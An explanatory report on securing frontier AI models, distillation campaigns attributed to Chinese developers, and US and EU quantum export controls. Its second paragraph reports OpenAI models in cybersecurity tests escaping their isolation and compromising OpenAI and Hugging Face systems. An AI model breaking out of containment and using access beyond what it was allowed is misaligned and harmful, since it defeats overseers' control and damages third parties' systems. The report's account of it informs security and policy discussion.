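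Two break-ins in autumn 2026, both by researchers testing defences, also suggest that the companies need to improve their security. Hacktron, a small Indian firm, hacked OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Another team reached Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service, through weaknesses in other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, calls this the scariest hack of that period. Neither case is evidence that anyone could have reached the weights, which should be much better protected. But staff discuss their work on Slack, so a spy looking for methods might learn a lot there.

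OpenAI has also had trouble containing its own models. During cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the incident and asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, agrees that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

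Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't protect frontier models from theft, even though companies have strong incentives to guard their intellectual property. A developer whose model is stolen loses some sales, but much of the harm could fall on people who never dealt with the company. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind one that doesn't, and a law that applies to both would remove that disadvantage.

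### What the defences do

The simplest defence is to keep the weights in fewer places and let fewer people reach them. *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected them to confine weights increasingly to data centres. Although most employees need to use a model, very few need a copy of it. For those few, a company can require two people to approve any transfer, so that one bribed or careless employee can't transfer the weights alone. This does not help if the two collude, or if the second approves every request without reading it.

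Encryption protects weights in storage, but ordinary computers have to decrypt them to run the model. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor, which protects the weights even from people who administer the machine. This matters most to developers that rent computers, because otherwise they have to trust the cloud provider's staff as well as their own. Developers still have to trust the chip's designer and everyone who handled the chip before it reached the data center.

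The main defence for methods is compartmentalisation, where each team knows only what it needs to. A researcher who improves the training data would not see the design of the next model. This makes it harder for researchers to build on one another's ideas or notice one another's mistakes. According to Rosen, isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the development of AI models.

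Some companies have started to arrange their offices this way. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has walled off areas with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, while staff outside Meta's Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

### Spies on the payroll

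The companies have also recruited people who worked in intelligence or counterintelligence. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. One of its directors is Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US service for electronic intelligence. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

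Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Constantin, that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states might put pressure on employees after they join. A background check at hiring would not catch that, so the company has to keep watching for signs of it.

On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said it was working with the companies on their defence and denied reports that it was slowing down technology. It named no country, incident or stolen item. The warning is believable because intelligence services have strong reason to target such companies, but it gives no basis for estimating how often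 they succeed.

The relationship benefits the companies. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which no private firm can buy. The relationship may also give officials more influence over companies whose products they want to use and regulate.

### Vetting by nationality

AI companies would lose many people they depend on if they barred Chinese nationals from sensitive work, as some people are tempted to recommend after Ding's case. The proposal has some merit, because a foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives at home. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 400 researchers from one country and that one in 200 would steal for that country. Excluding them all would remove two thieves and 398 honest researchers, some of whom would take what they know to a competitor, perhaps in the same country. The June 2026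 order on Anthropic's models had a similar effect for a few weeks by barring the company's own foreign engineers from the model.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. A spy can use a false identity, and an intelligence service can bribe a citizen. In Ding's case, the useful warning signs were that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account and ran a company on the side. Upload monitoring and checks on outside jobs would have applied equally to an American who did the same things.

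This answer works less well at levels 4 and 5, where government-standard vetting may exclude many foreigners even if the company doesn't intend to select people by nationality. A developer can limit this effect by applying the vetting only to the small group who handle the weights. It can't easily do the same for methods, because hundreds of researchers may need to know them.

### Secrecy and outside safety research

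Tight security also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's arguments using only the company's internal report. The reviewers wrote it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers have to take more on trust when the company under review can block publication.

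The conflict between protecting a model's weights and letting outside researchers study it seems manageable. Researchers can run supervised experiments on the company's machines without taking a copy of the weights. They would lose some freedom, but they could still test most of the model's important behavior.

Methods are a harder problem, because a reviewer who wants to know whether a model's training could have taught it to deceive needs to know how the company trained it, and a spy would want the same information. Every reviewer is one more person who could leak it. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future, because Anthropic had announced greater access for evaluators by the time their review appeared. A company could vet a handful of reviewers as strictly as its own staff, which would provide some scrutiny, though far less than when any university researcher could read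 how a model was made and look for flaws.

### Does a fast frontier make theft pointless?

If a stolen model goes out of date within months, that is a good argument against spending heavily to protect old models. The argument is much weaker when a spy has lasting access, or when the theft includes methods that improve several generations of models.

It also assumes that a thief wants to keep up with the frontier. Some thieves may want a model for one particular task, and having it a few weeks before others could be enough. A stolen model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to an attacker immediately, even if a free model can do the same within months.

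The companies' recent work on cryptography is the clearest example. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods and plan to move their own systems to new encryption by mid-2027.

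A thief might value these discoveries more than weights or training methods. They may not stay secret for long, since, as the companies point out, "American labs are not the only research labs". But even a short-lived secret could do lasting damage. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Changing the encryption in 2027 will protect new messages, but not those already recorded.

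## Copying AI models through their outputs

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, without breaking into anything. This technique is called distillation. The developer sends many prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, then collects its answers and discards the poor ones. The developer then adjusts the weights of the model in training, called the student, step by step so that it becomes more likely to give the same answers. If this works, the student also gets better at similar questions outside the collection.

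### The original method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed distillation at Google to turn large models into small ones that cost less to run. Their models classified images and sounds. Such a model computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>* for each possible class *i* and converts the scores into probabilities:

*q<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*τ*)

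The temperature *τ* is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a picture of a BMW scores 10 for "BMW", 5 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At *τ* = 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At *τ* = 5 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. A student that trains on the correct label learns only that the picture is a BMW. The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot, and the higher temperature makes the smaller probabilities large enough to affect training.

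The student learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

*L* = (1 − *α*) *τ*² *H*(*p*, *q*) + *α* *H*(*y*, *q*′)

Here *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the same high temperature, *q*′ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and *y* is the correct label. The cross-entropy *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *q<sub>i</sub>* is smallest, for a given *p*, when *q* equals *p*. The first part therefore trains the student to match the teacher, and the second trains it to give the right answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small *α*. The factor *τ*² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the first part's effect on training by about that factor.

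In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large network's probabilities, it made 74 errors, which closed 91% of the gap. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against the missing digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" when it saw other digits.

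### When the customer sees only text

A language model makes a similar calculation for each token (a word or part of a word). It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. The model's owner can use all these probabilities, but a customer usually sees only the tokens it picked. The loss is then

*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *q*(*w<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

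where *x* is the prompt and *w<sub>t</sub>* is token number *t* of the teacher's answer. With an unlimited supply of answers, this would train the same student as matching the teacher's full probabilities at temperature 1. With a limited supply, the student misses most of the small probabilities, since a token with a chance of one in a million turns up about once in a million tries. Distilling from text therefore takes many more examples. On the other hand, the two models don't need to share a vocabulary.

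Written-out reasoning makes up for some of the loss. If the teacher answers a mathematics problem with a single number, the student has almost nothing to imitate, whereas a 400-word worked solution gives it hundreds of tokens to learn from and shows which steps lead to the number. Developers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary, partly to make copying harder.

A teacher model can also score several answers generated by the student model, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Because judging an answer can be easier than writing one, a student trained this way is not strictly limited to the teacher's level.

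### What sets it apart

Distillation can't deliver a whole model the way stealing its weights can. Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, made this point in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, where she described distillation as a way to speed up or skip some phases of training. The developer still has to build and train a capable student model, which learns only what the prompts bring out of the original.

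Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash, and academics distil commercial models for research, which the companies mostly tolerate if nobody builds a competing product. Model outputs are also common on the public web, so a developer that collects web pages will train on some of them without querying the model that produced them. Claude's turns of phrase in a Chinese model's output are therefore weak evidence of a distillation campaign. Account records are better evidence, but only the American companies hold them.

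### The companies' accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, use of software tools, coding, vision |
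| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could reach. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent near-identical prompts about the same narrow skills. It also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

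These details are specific, and a company would risk a lot by inventing them. But Anthropic described its records without publishing them, and it has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accused and has long supported controls on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are, because observers credit Chinese ingenuity for advances that came partly from American models.

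DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each exchange yields 1,500 words (an invented figure), all 16 million total about 24 billion words. That is under 1% of the several trillion words developers first use to train a large model, but it would be a lot of material for the later stages, which use smaller, better datasets to teach the model particular skills.

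Other American companies made similar complaints. In a February letter to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation" (quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini (The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). These exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day and came after Anthropic had announced stronger defences.

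Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The accused companies allegedly gained access through resellers and accounts in false names, and spread their requests so widely that banning one account made little difference.

### The government's accusations

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the government knew. The public had been able to use Fable for only about 25 days by then, because of the June export order. Unless Moonshot had other access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages of training Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

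The most official statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory issued on 8 September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

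The agencies can draw on intelligence that the companies lack, so their agreement adds weight. But the advisory contains errors that a careful reviewer should have caught. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model free for anyone to download and build on, so using its outputs is hard to call an attack. These errors don't clear the six companies, but they are a reason to treat the broader claim about a "core" strategy with caution.

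### The replies from China

China's commerce ministry answered the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had also said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

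The ministry is right about the technique, which the three US agencies also consider legitimate. But its reply leaves out the false accounts, which are the main part of the complaint. American companies that distil Chinese models can mostly do so openly, because Chinese developers publish the weights, often under permissive licences.

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter.

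### Washington's response

Kratsios set out the government's policy in memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. Under the memorandum, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration will share information with American companies about who is distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". The memorandum is a non-binding policy statement and came with no sanctions, according to The Next Web. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about three of the Chinese companies.

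Congress is considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which members introduced in the House on 15 April. It would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the executive branch identifies the foreign companies that have extracted abilities from American models, and the networks that sold them false accounts.
2. It publishes their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and updates its findings every year for three years.
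3. A committee of officials votes on whether to add each company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which makes exports to a listed organisation subject to a licence.
4. The president may also freeze a company's American assets, but doesn't have to.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

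According to 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, critics want a narrower definition because the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, because a listing might otherwise depend on claims by the company's American competitors. Both changes would improve the bill, which would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

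A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the federal standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean entities. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

The companies could already catch more copying by sharing information, since a network that Anthropic bans may move to OpenAI. They hold back because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. An article in Just Security argues that sharing narrow security information would probably be lawful, but that company lawyers will be too cautious to rely on this. In 2014 the US competition authorities removed a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information by publishing a policy statement, and they could easily do the same here.

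The agencies also advise companies to detect suspicious use and subtly alter the answers to make them less useful for training. But a customer wrongly suspected of misuse would unknowingly pay for worse answers, and Toner warns that most countermeasures will affect some legitimate users. In October Anthropic took the less deceptive step of stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a practice that had helped them extract its models' reasoning, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

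### Would sanctions work?

Just Security proposes first adding companies to the Entity List, then issuing an emergency order against the people and resellers involved, and finally freezing the companies' assets. The pressure would rise gradually, so a company could end it by stopping the copying. An official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Zhou reports that the administration had listed nobody for distillation by mid-October.

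Z.AI's record gives reason to doubt the first phase. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, under its other name, Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's armed forces. But NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from American models. A listing restricts exports, so it doesn't forbid using a hosted model if that use is not an export. Anthropic's terms already forbade it, and people used fake accounts to get round them. A listing does make chips harder to buy, which may hurt a developer more than losing access to Claude.

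### Is it theft?

The bill's title calls this "model theft", although nobody takes the model itself. American law provides three better-defined claims, but each covers only part of what happened.

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to establish. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the Chinese companies had violated their terms of service, according to Toner. But breaking a contract is not normally theft, and the usual remedy is to sue for damages, which is of little use against a customer in China who signed up under a false name.

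Trade secret law comes closer to treating this copying as theft, and the case depends on how the company got the answers. The law protects only information that is kept secret, and a model gives its answers to anyone who pays. US law also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. But it forbids acquiring a secret by misrepresentation, and using tens of thousands of fake accounts looks a lot like that. Toner thinks that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as trade secret theft. The claim seems most promising for reasoning that the developer deliberately hides. Just Security calls the question novel and suggests that the law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, though either law would be hard to enforce against people in China.

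Copyright is the least promising legal claim against this copying. In the United States it protects works by human authors, so an answer that a model wrote by itself probably has no copyright. AI companies' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Even if an answer were protected, copyright would cover only its expression, not the model's skill that produced it.

The American developers who complain about copying trained their own models largely on text that other people wrote, mostly without asking or paying, and many of those people are now suing them. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used fraud to get past deliberate barriers, that authors can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has its own reason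 to keep these abilities out of China's armed forces.

The third reply is the most persuasive, but it justifies government action without showing that distillation is theft. The first is weaker than it seems, because Just Security concedes that the American developers' scraping may also have broken websites' terms. The distillers behaved better in one respect, since they often bought subscriptions, while most authors whose work was scraped received nothing. Anyone who calls distillation theft because it takes the value of others' work without consent will find it hard to excuse how the developers trained the teacher model.

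If the accusations are true, these campaigns are wrong because they are deceptive, which makes them a form of concealed transfer, like a research partnership whose sponsor hides its identity. By this standard, a Chinese company that openly bought access from a seller that allowed it would have done nothing wrong. A government that would still want to prevent that transfer is worried about the abilities being transferred, even with the seller's consent.

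### How much of China's progress it explains

American officials don't fully agree about distillation. The three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios conceded in NSTM-4 that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals. He said they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is to be expected, because a student model improves at whatever its developer asked the teacher model about, and developers tend to ask about the skills that benchmarks measure.

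Toner thinks it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely, and gives at least as much weight to other factors, including the ability of their own engineers. The small number of companies near the frontier is some evidence for this. Customers around the world can buy answers from Claude, and some are willing to break the terms of service, so if answers were enough, many companies would have built something close to the frontier. Distillation also can't explain how Chinese developers train models with trillions of parameters on limited hardware, since a teacher model's answers contain little of that know-how.

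There is some evidence on the other side. Z.AI planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one unnamed person who attributed the delay partly to improved American safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI was relying on the outputs of American models for something it couldn't quickly replace. But the safeguards could account for a week of the delay or most of it. In the same month, the company released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it says performs as well as models of two to three trillion parameters.

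Hinton and colleagues measured what their teacher contributed by training the same small network with and without it. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can run that comparison for Kimi or GLM. Counting exchanges is no substitute, since a model may learn more from a few thousand well-chosen solutions than from a million routine ones. Just Security, which favours sanctions, also accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company, and sees the assessment in the House bill as a way to find out. The officials who carry it out will have the American companies' logs and perhaps some intelligence, but will still have to estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without the American answers.

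## Protecting quantum research

A quantum computer's answers reveal almost nothing about how to build one, unlike an AI model's answers, which a rival can use to train its own model. To catch up in quantum technology, a rival needs equipment that few firms make and people who know how to use it. Governments have concentrated on the equipment. The protection this gives varies by branch, because computing, sensing and communication have different security uses and some are much closer to practical use than others.

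### Code-breaking, navigation and secure links

The main security use of quantum computing is code-breaking. A large enough machine could defeat elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many websites, messages and cryptocurrencies. The obstacle is that physical qubits, the hardware units of quantum information, make errors so often that engineers have to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Network World (2026) puts the usual number at hundreds or even thousands of physical qubits per logical qubit.

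In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break this kind of cryptography. The best estimate from 2023 was about 9 million, according to Chippr Robotics' *The Quantum Threat to Cryptocurrency is Closer Than You Think*. IBM's Condor, one of the largest quantum chips, has 1,121 qubits. Gidney, one of the Google researchers, puts the chance of a code-breaking machine within years above 10% but not above 50% in the blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026).

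A rival building a quantum computer from superconducting chips, as Google and IBM do, would need refrigerators that cool almost to absolute zero, a factory that can make thousands of nearly identical qubits, and electronics to control them. Scientists publish many of their error-correction methods, so a thief would gain only from stealing the ones companies keep secret. Experienced staff are probably harder to replace than any of these.

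Quantum sensors use atoms to measure time, acceleration, gravity or magnetic fields very precisely. A submarine could use them to navigate without satellites, and an opponent might use them to detect the submarine. Sensing is the branch of quantum research closest to military use, and atomic clocks have flown on navigation satellites for decades. According to The Quantum Insider's *QuIC Report*, the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC), a trade association, wants the EU to focus on dual-use sensors such as optical clocks and compact accelerometers. The physics of these instruments is mostly public, so a rival would gain more from learning how to make one small and sturdy enough to work on a ship.

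The main security use of quantum communication is to distribute encryption keys. Short links already work, but large networks are further off. Britain aims to deploy advanced networks at scale by 2035, according to IEEE ComSoc. A rival would want single-photon sources and detectors, and perhaps the engineering that lets quantum signals share ordinary optical fibre. QuIC considers Europe a leader in quantum communication, while China leads in counts of research papers. A leak would probably do limited harm, because new encryption methods that run on ordinary computers can protect most messages against quantum code-breaking.

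### The American rule of September 2024

The main US control is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which took effect on 6 September 2024. Its quantum entries cover computing, while older entries on encryption equipment, clocks and navigation instruments cover some quantum sensors and communication devices.

Under the rule, whether an exporter needs a licence for a quantum computer depends on how many working physical qubits it has and how often its C-NOT gates make errors. A C-NOT gate flips one qubit depending on the state of a neighbouring qubit. The fewer qubits a machine has, the more accurate these gates must be before the exporter needs a licence.

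| Physical qubits | Licence needed if the average C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| Under 34 | No licence needed under this entry |
| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A chip the size of Condor, for instance, would need a licence if its average error were 0.6% or lower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasons that a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a large one with poor qubits, and that large machines can tolerate more errors because they have spare qubits for correcting them. The error limit changes abruptly between bands, so a 99-qubit machine with an error of 0.05% isn't controlled, but a 100-qubit machine with the same error is. The entry excludes annealing machines, a specialised type that can't run general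 quantum programs.

Most of the rule's practical effect may come from its controls on parts and materials:

| Item | What it is for | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration systems | Keeping qubits cold enough to work | At least 600 milliwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin for over 48 hours |
| Cryogenic control chips | Moving electronics next to the qubits, which saves cabling and time | Designed for 4.5 kelvin or colder |
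| Parametric amplifiers | Reading the qubits' very weak signals | Set temperatures, frequencies and noise |
| Cryogenic wafer probers | Testing many cold chips quickly | Set specifications |
| Purified silicon and germanium | Making qubits from the spin of particles | Set shares of particular isotopes |
| Qubit chips, control and measurement devices | Building the computer itself | Specially designed for a controlled computer |

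BIS chose the cooling limit because researchers tend to use weaker refrigerators for basic science and the strongest ones for large quantum computers. It concedes that the distinction is "not clear-cut", so some physicists whose work is unrelated to code-breaking will need a licence for their equipment.

The licence requirement applies worldwide, but BIS presumes approval for a group of close partners and denial for countries such as China and Russia. It decides other cases individually. Countries with equivalent controls can receive the items without an individual licence. BIS corrected the rule in December 2024, and the changes that FR Tracker reproduces fix cross-references and numbering. The thresholds appear unchanged since.

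The rule has gaps. In its published opinions, BIS does not treat remote use of software as an export, so someone abroad could probably run programs on a controlled quantum computer over the internet without a licence. The number of physical qubits may also become a poor guide to what a machine can do. In April 2026 the American company QuEra claimed an error-correction method that needs only two physical qubits for each logical one. The Google attack needs about 1,175 logical qubits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). At QuEra's ratio, it would need about 2,350 physical qubits, barely above the top threshold. A machine that computes will probably need more physical qubits per logical one, but a big improvement in the ratio would still bring code-breaking much closer to the sizes in the table.

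### What does a limit of 34 qubits protect?

A large ordinary server can simulate any calculation that a 34-qubit machine can do. The full state of *n* qubits is 2<sup>*n*</sup> complex numbers, which take 16 bytes each at standard precision. For 34 qubits, that is about 17.2 billion numbers, or 275 gigabytes. The simulation also has no errors, so its answers are more accurate than the machine's.

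Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed for exact simulation, which soon becomes impractical. At 50 qubits the state takes up 18 petabytes, or twice that with the 32-byte numbers that Futurum Group's *Quantum QuickTake* assumes. When the quantum computing company Quantinuum upgraded a machine from 32 to 56 qubits, it stopped offering an exact commercial emulator. Yet the rule sets the same error limit for 56 qubits as for 34. If BIS had wanted to control only calculations that ordinary computers can't match, it would have started the band higher.

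BIS gives a different reason, that 34 qubits at this error rate represent "a high level of technological sophistication". The limit therefore protects the ability to make very good qubits. If a program uses 5,000 two-qubit operations and their errors are independent, it runs without an error about 61% of the time at an error rate of 0.01%, but less than 1% of the time at 0.1%. A manufacturer that can reach the lower rate has solved problems that would also hold back a much larger machine, and a foreign buyer could take one of its machines apart to see how.

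This is a sensible reason for the error limit, but it doesn't explain the number 34. BIS published no calculation for it, and 30 or 40 would seem to work as well. A rival could learn a lot about building quantum computers from a 50-qubit machine with an error ten times the limit, yet this entry doesn't require a licence to sell one.

### Why foreign staff got an exception

Under the general deemed export rule, a Chinese engineer in an American quantum company would need a licence to see controlled technology. BIS decided that requiring such licences would be "devastating" to progress in quantum technology. Temporary residents earn more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States, and companies around the world compete for too few specialists. Carl Williams, a consultant and former government scientist, said that about half the technical workforce is foreign and that the largest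 group comes from China (Zhang, 2024, *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers*).

BIS therefore issued a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for. It allows the rule's quantum technology and software to be shared with people whose latest citizenship or permanent residency is in a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran. People from most other countries already didn't need a licence. The permission includes new hires, whereas a similar one for an advanced chip technology in the same rule covers only staff from these countries whom companies already employed on 6 September 2024.

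In return, employers must send BIS each year roughly the information they would put in a licence application for each person, and they have 30 days to report when someone leaves. BIS can then require a licence for anyone whose access concerns it. The reporting requirement was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*.

For students, the requirements depend on whether the work is open. A Chinese doctoral student who helps design a qubit chip for publication is doing fundamental research, which needs neither a licence nor a report. If a company lends the group a confidential chip design that the rule controls, the student may see it under the general licence, but the university has to report the release. The general licence does not apply if the student or another party to the release is on certain US restricted lists. In the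 infrared laboratory described earlier, the same student would have needed a licence to see the confidential detector design.

The exception still lets a rival acquire expertise, the most valuable thing in the field. An American company can't easily ship a powerful refrigerator to China, but it can teach a Chinese engineer to design the chips that go inside one, and the engineer can then go home. The report on the engineer's departure arrives after the engineer has learned the skill. BIS was probably still right to make the exception, because shutting out a large part of the workforce would hurt American research immediately, and many of those people would take their skills to a competitor.

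The exception may not last. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told Zhang that the agency was "keeping the status quo" while it gathered information, and would probably decide later whether to change it. BIS also asked the public what would happen if it withdrew the permission. Williams thought the reporting alone would be a heavy burden for start-ups, which often have no export lawyer.

### Controls in other countries

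Governments normally agree on export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that keeps a common list of dual-use items. Any member can block a change to the list. Russia has done so since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Like-minded governments therefore wrote similar controls into their own laws. Britain's took effect in April 2024, Canada's in July and Japan's in September. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden also adopted national lists of emerging technologies, which differ in wording and coverage.

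The EU then added quantum computers to its common list in an update that took effect on 15 November 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The new entries also cover cryogenic electronics, amplifiers, cooling systems and wafer probers (Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025)), much the same equipment as the American rule covers. The EU published its next annual update on 19 November 2026 (AEB's *Check your material master*).

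European participation matters because Europe makes much of the equipment. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, which found that Europe has fewer leading quantum computing companies than the United States but disproportionate influence over the technologies they depend on. A US ban on selling cryogenic refrigerators would achieve little if Bluefors, the leading manufacturer, could still sell them from Finland.

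European firms complain that licensing is slow. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that QuIC wants the EU to add South Korea to EU001, a general licence for exports to trusted countries. But QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take, so it is hard to judge how much harm the delays do.
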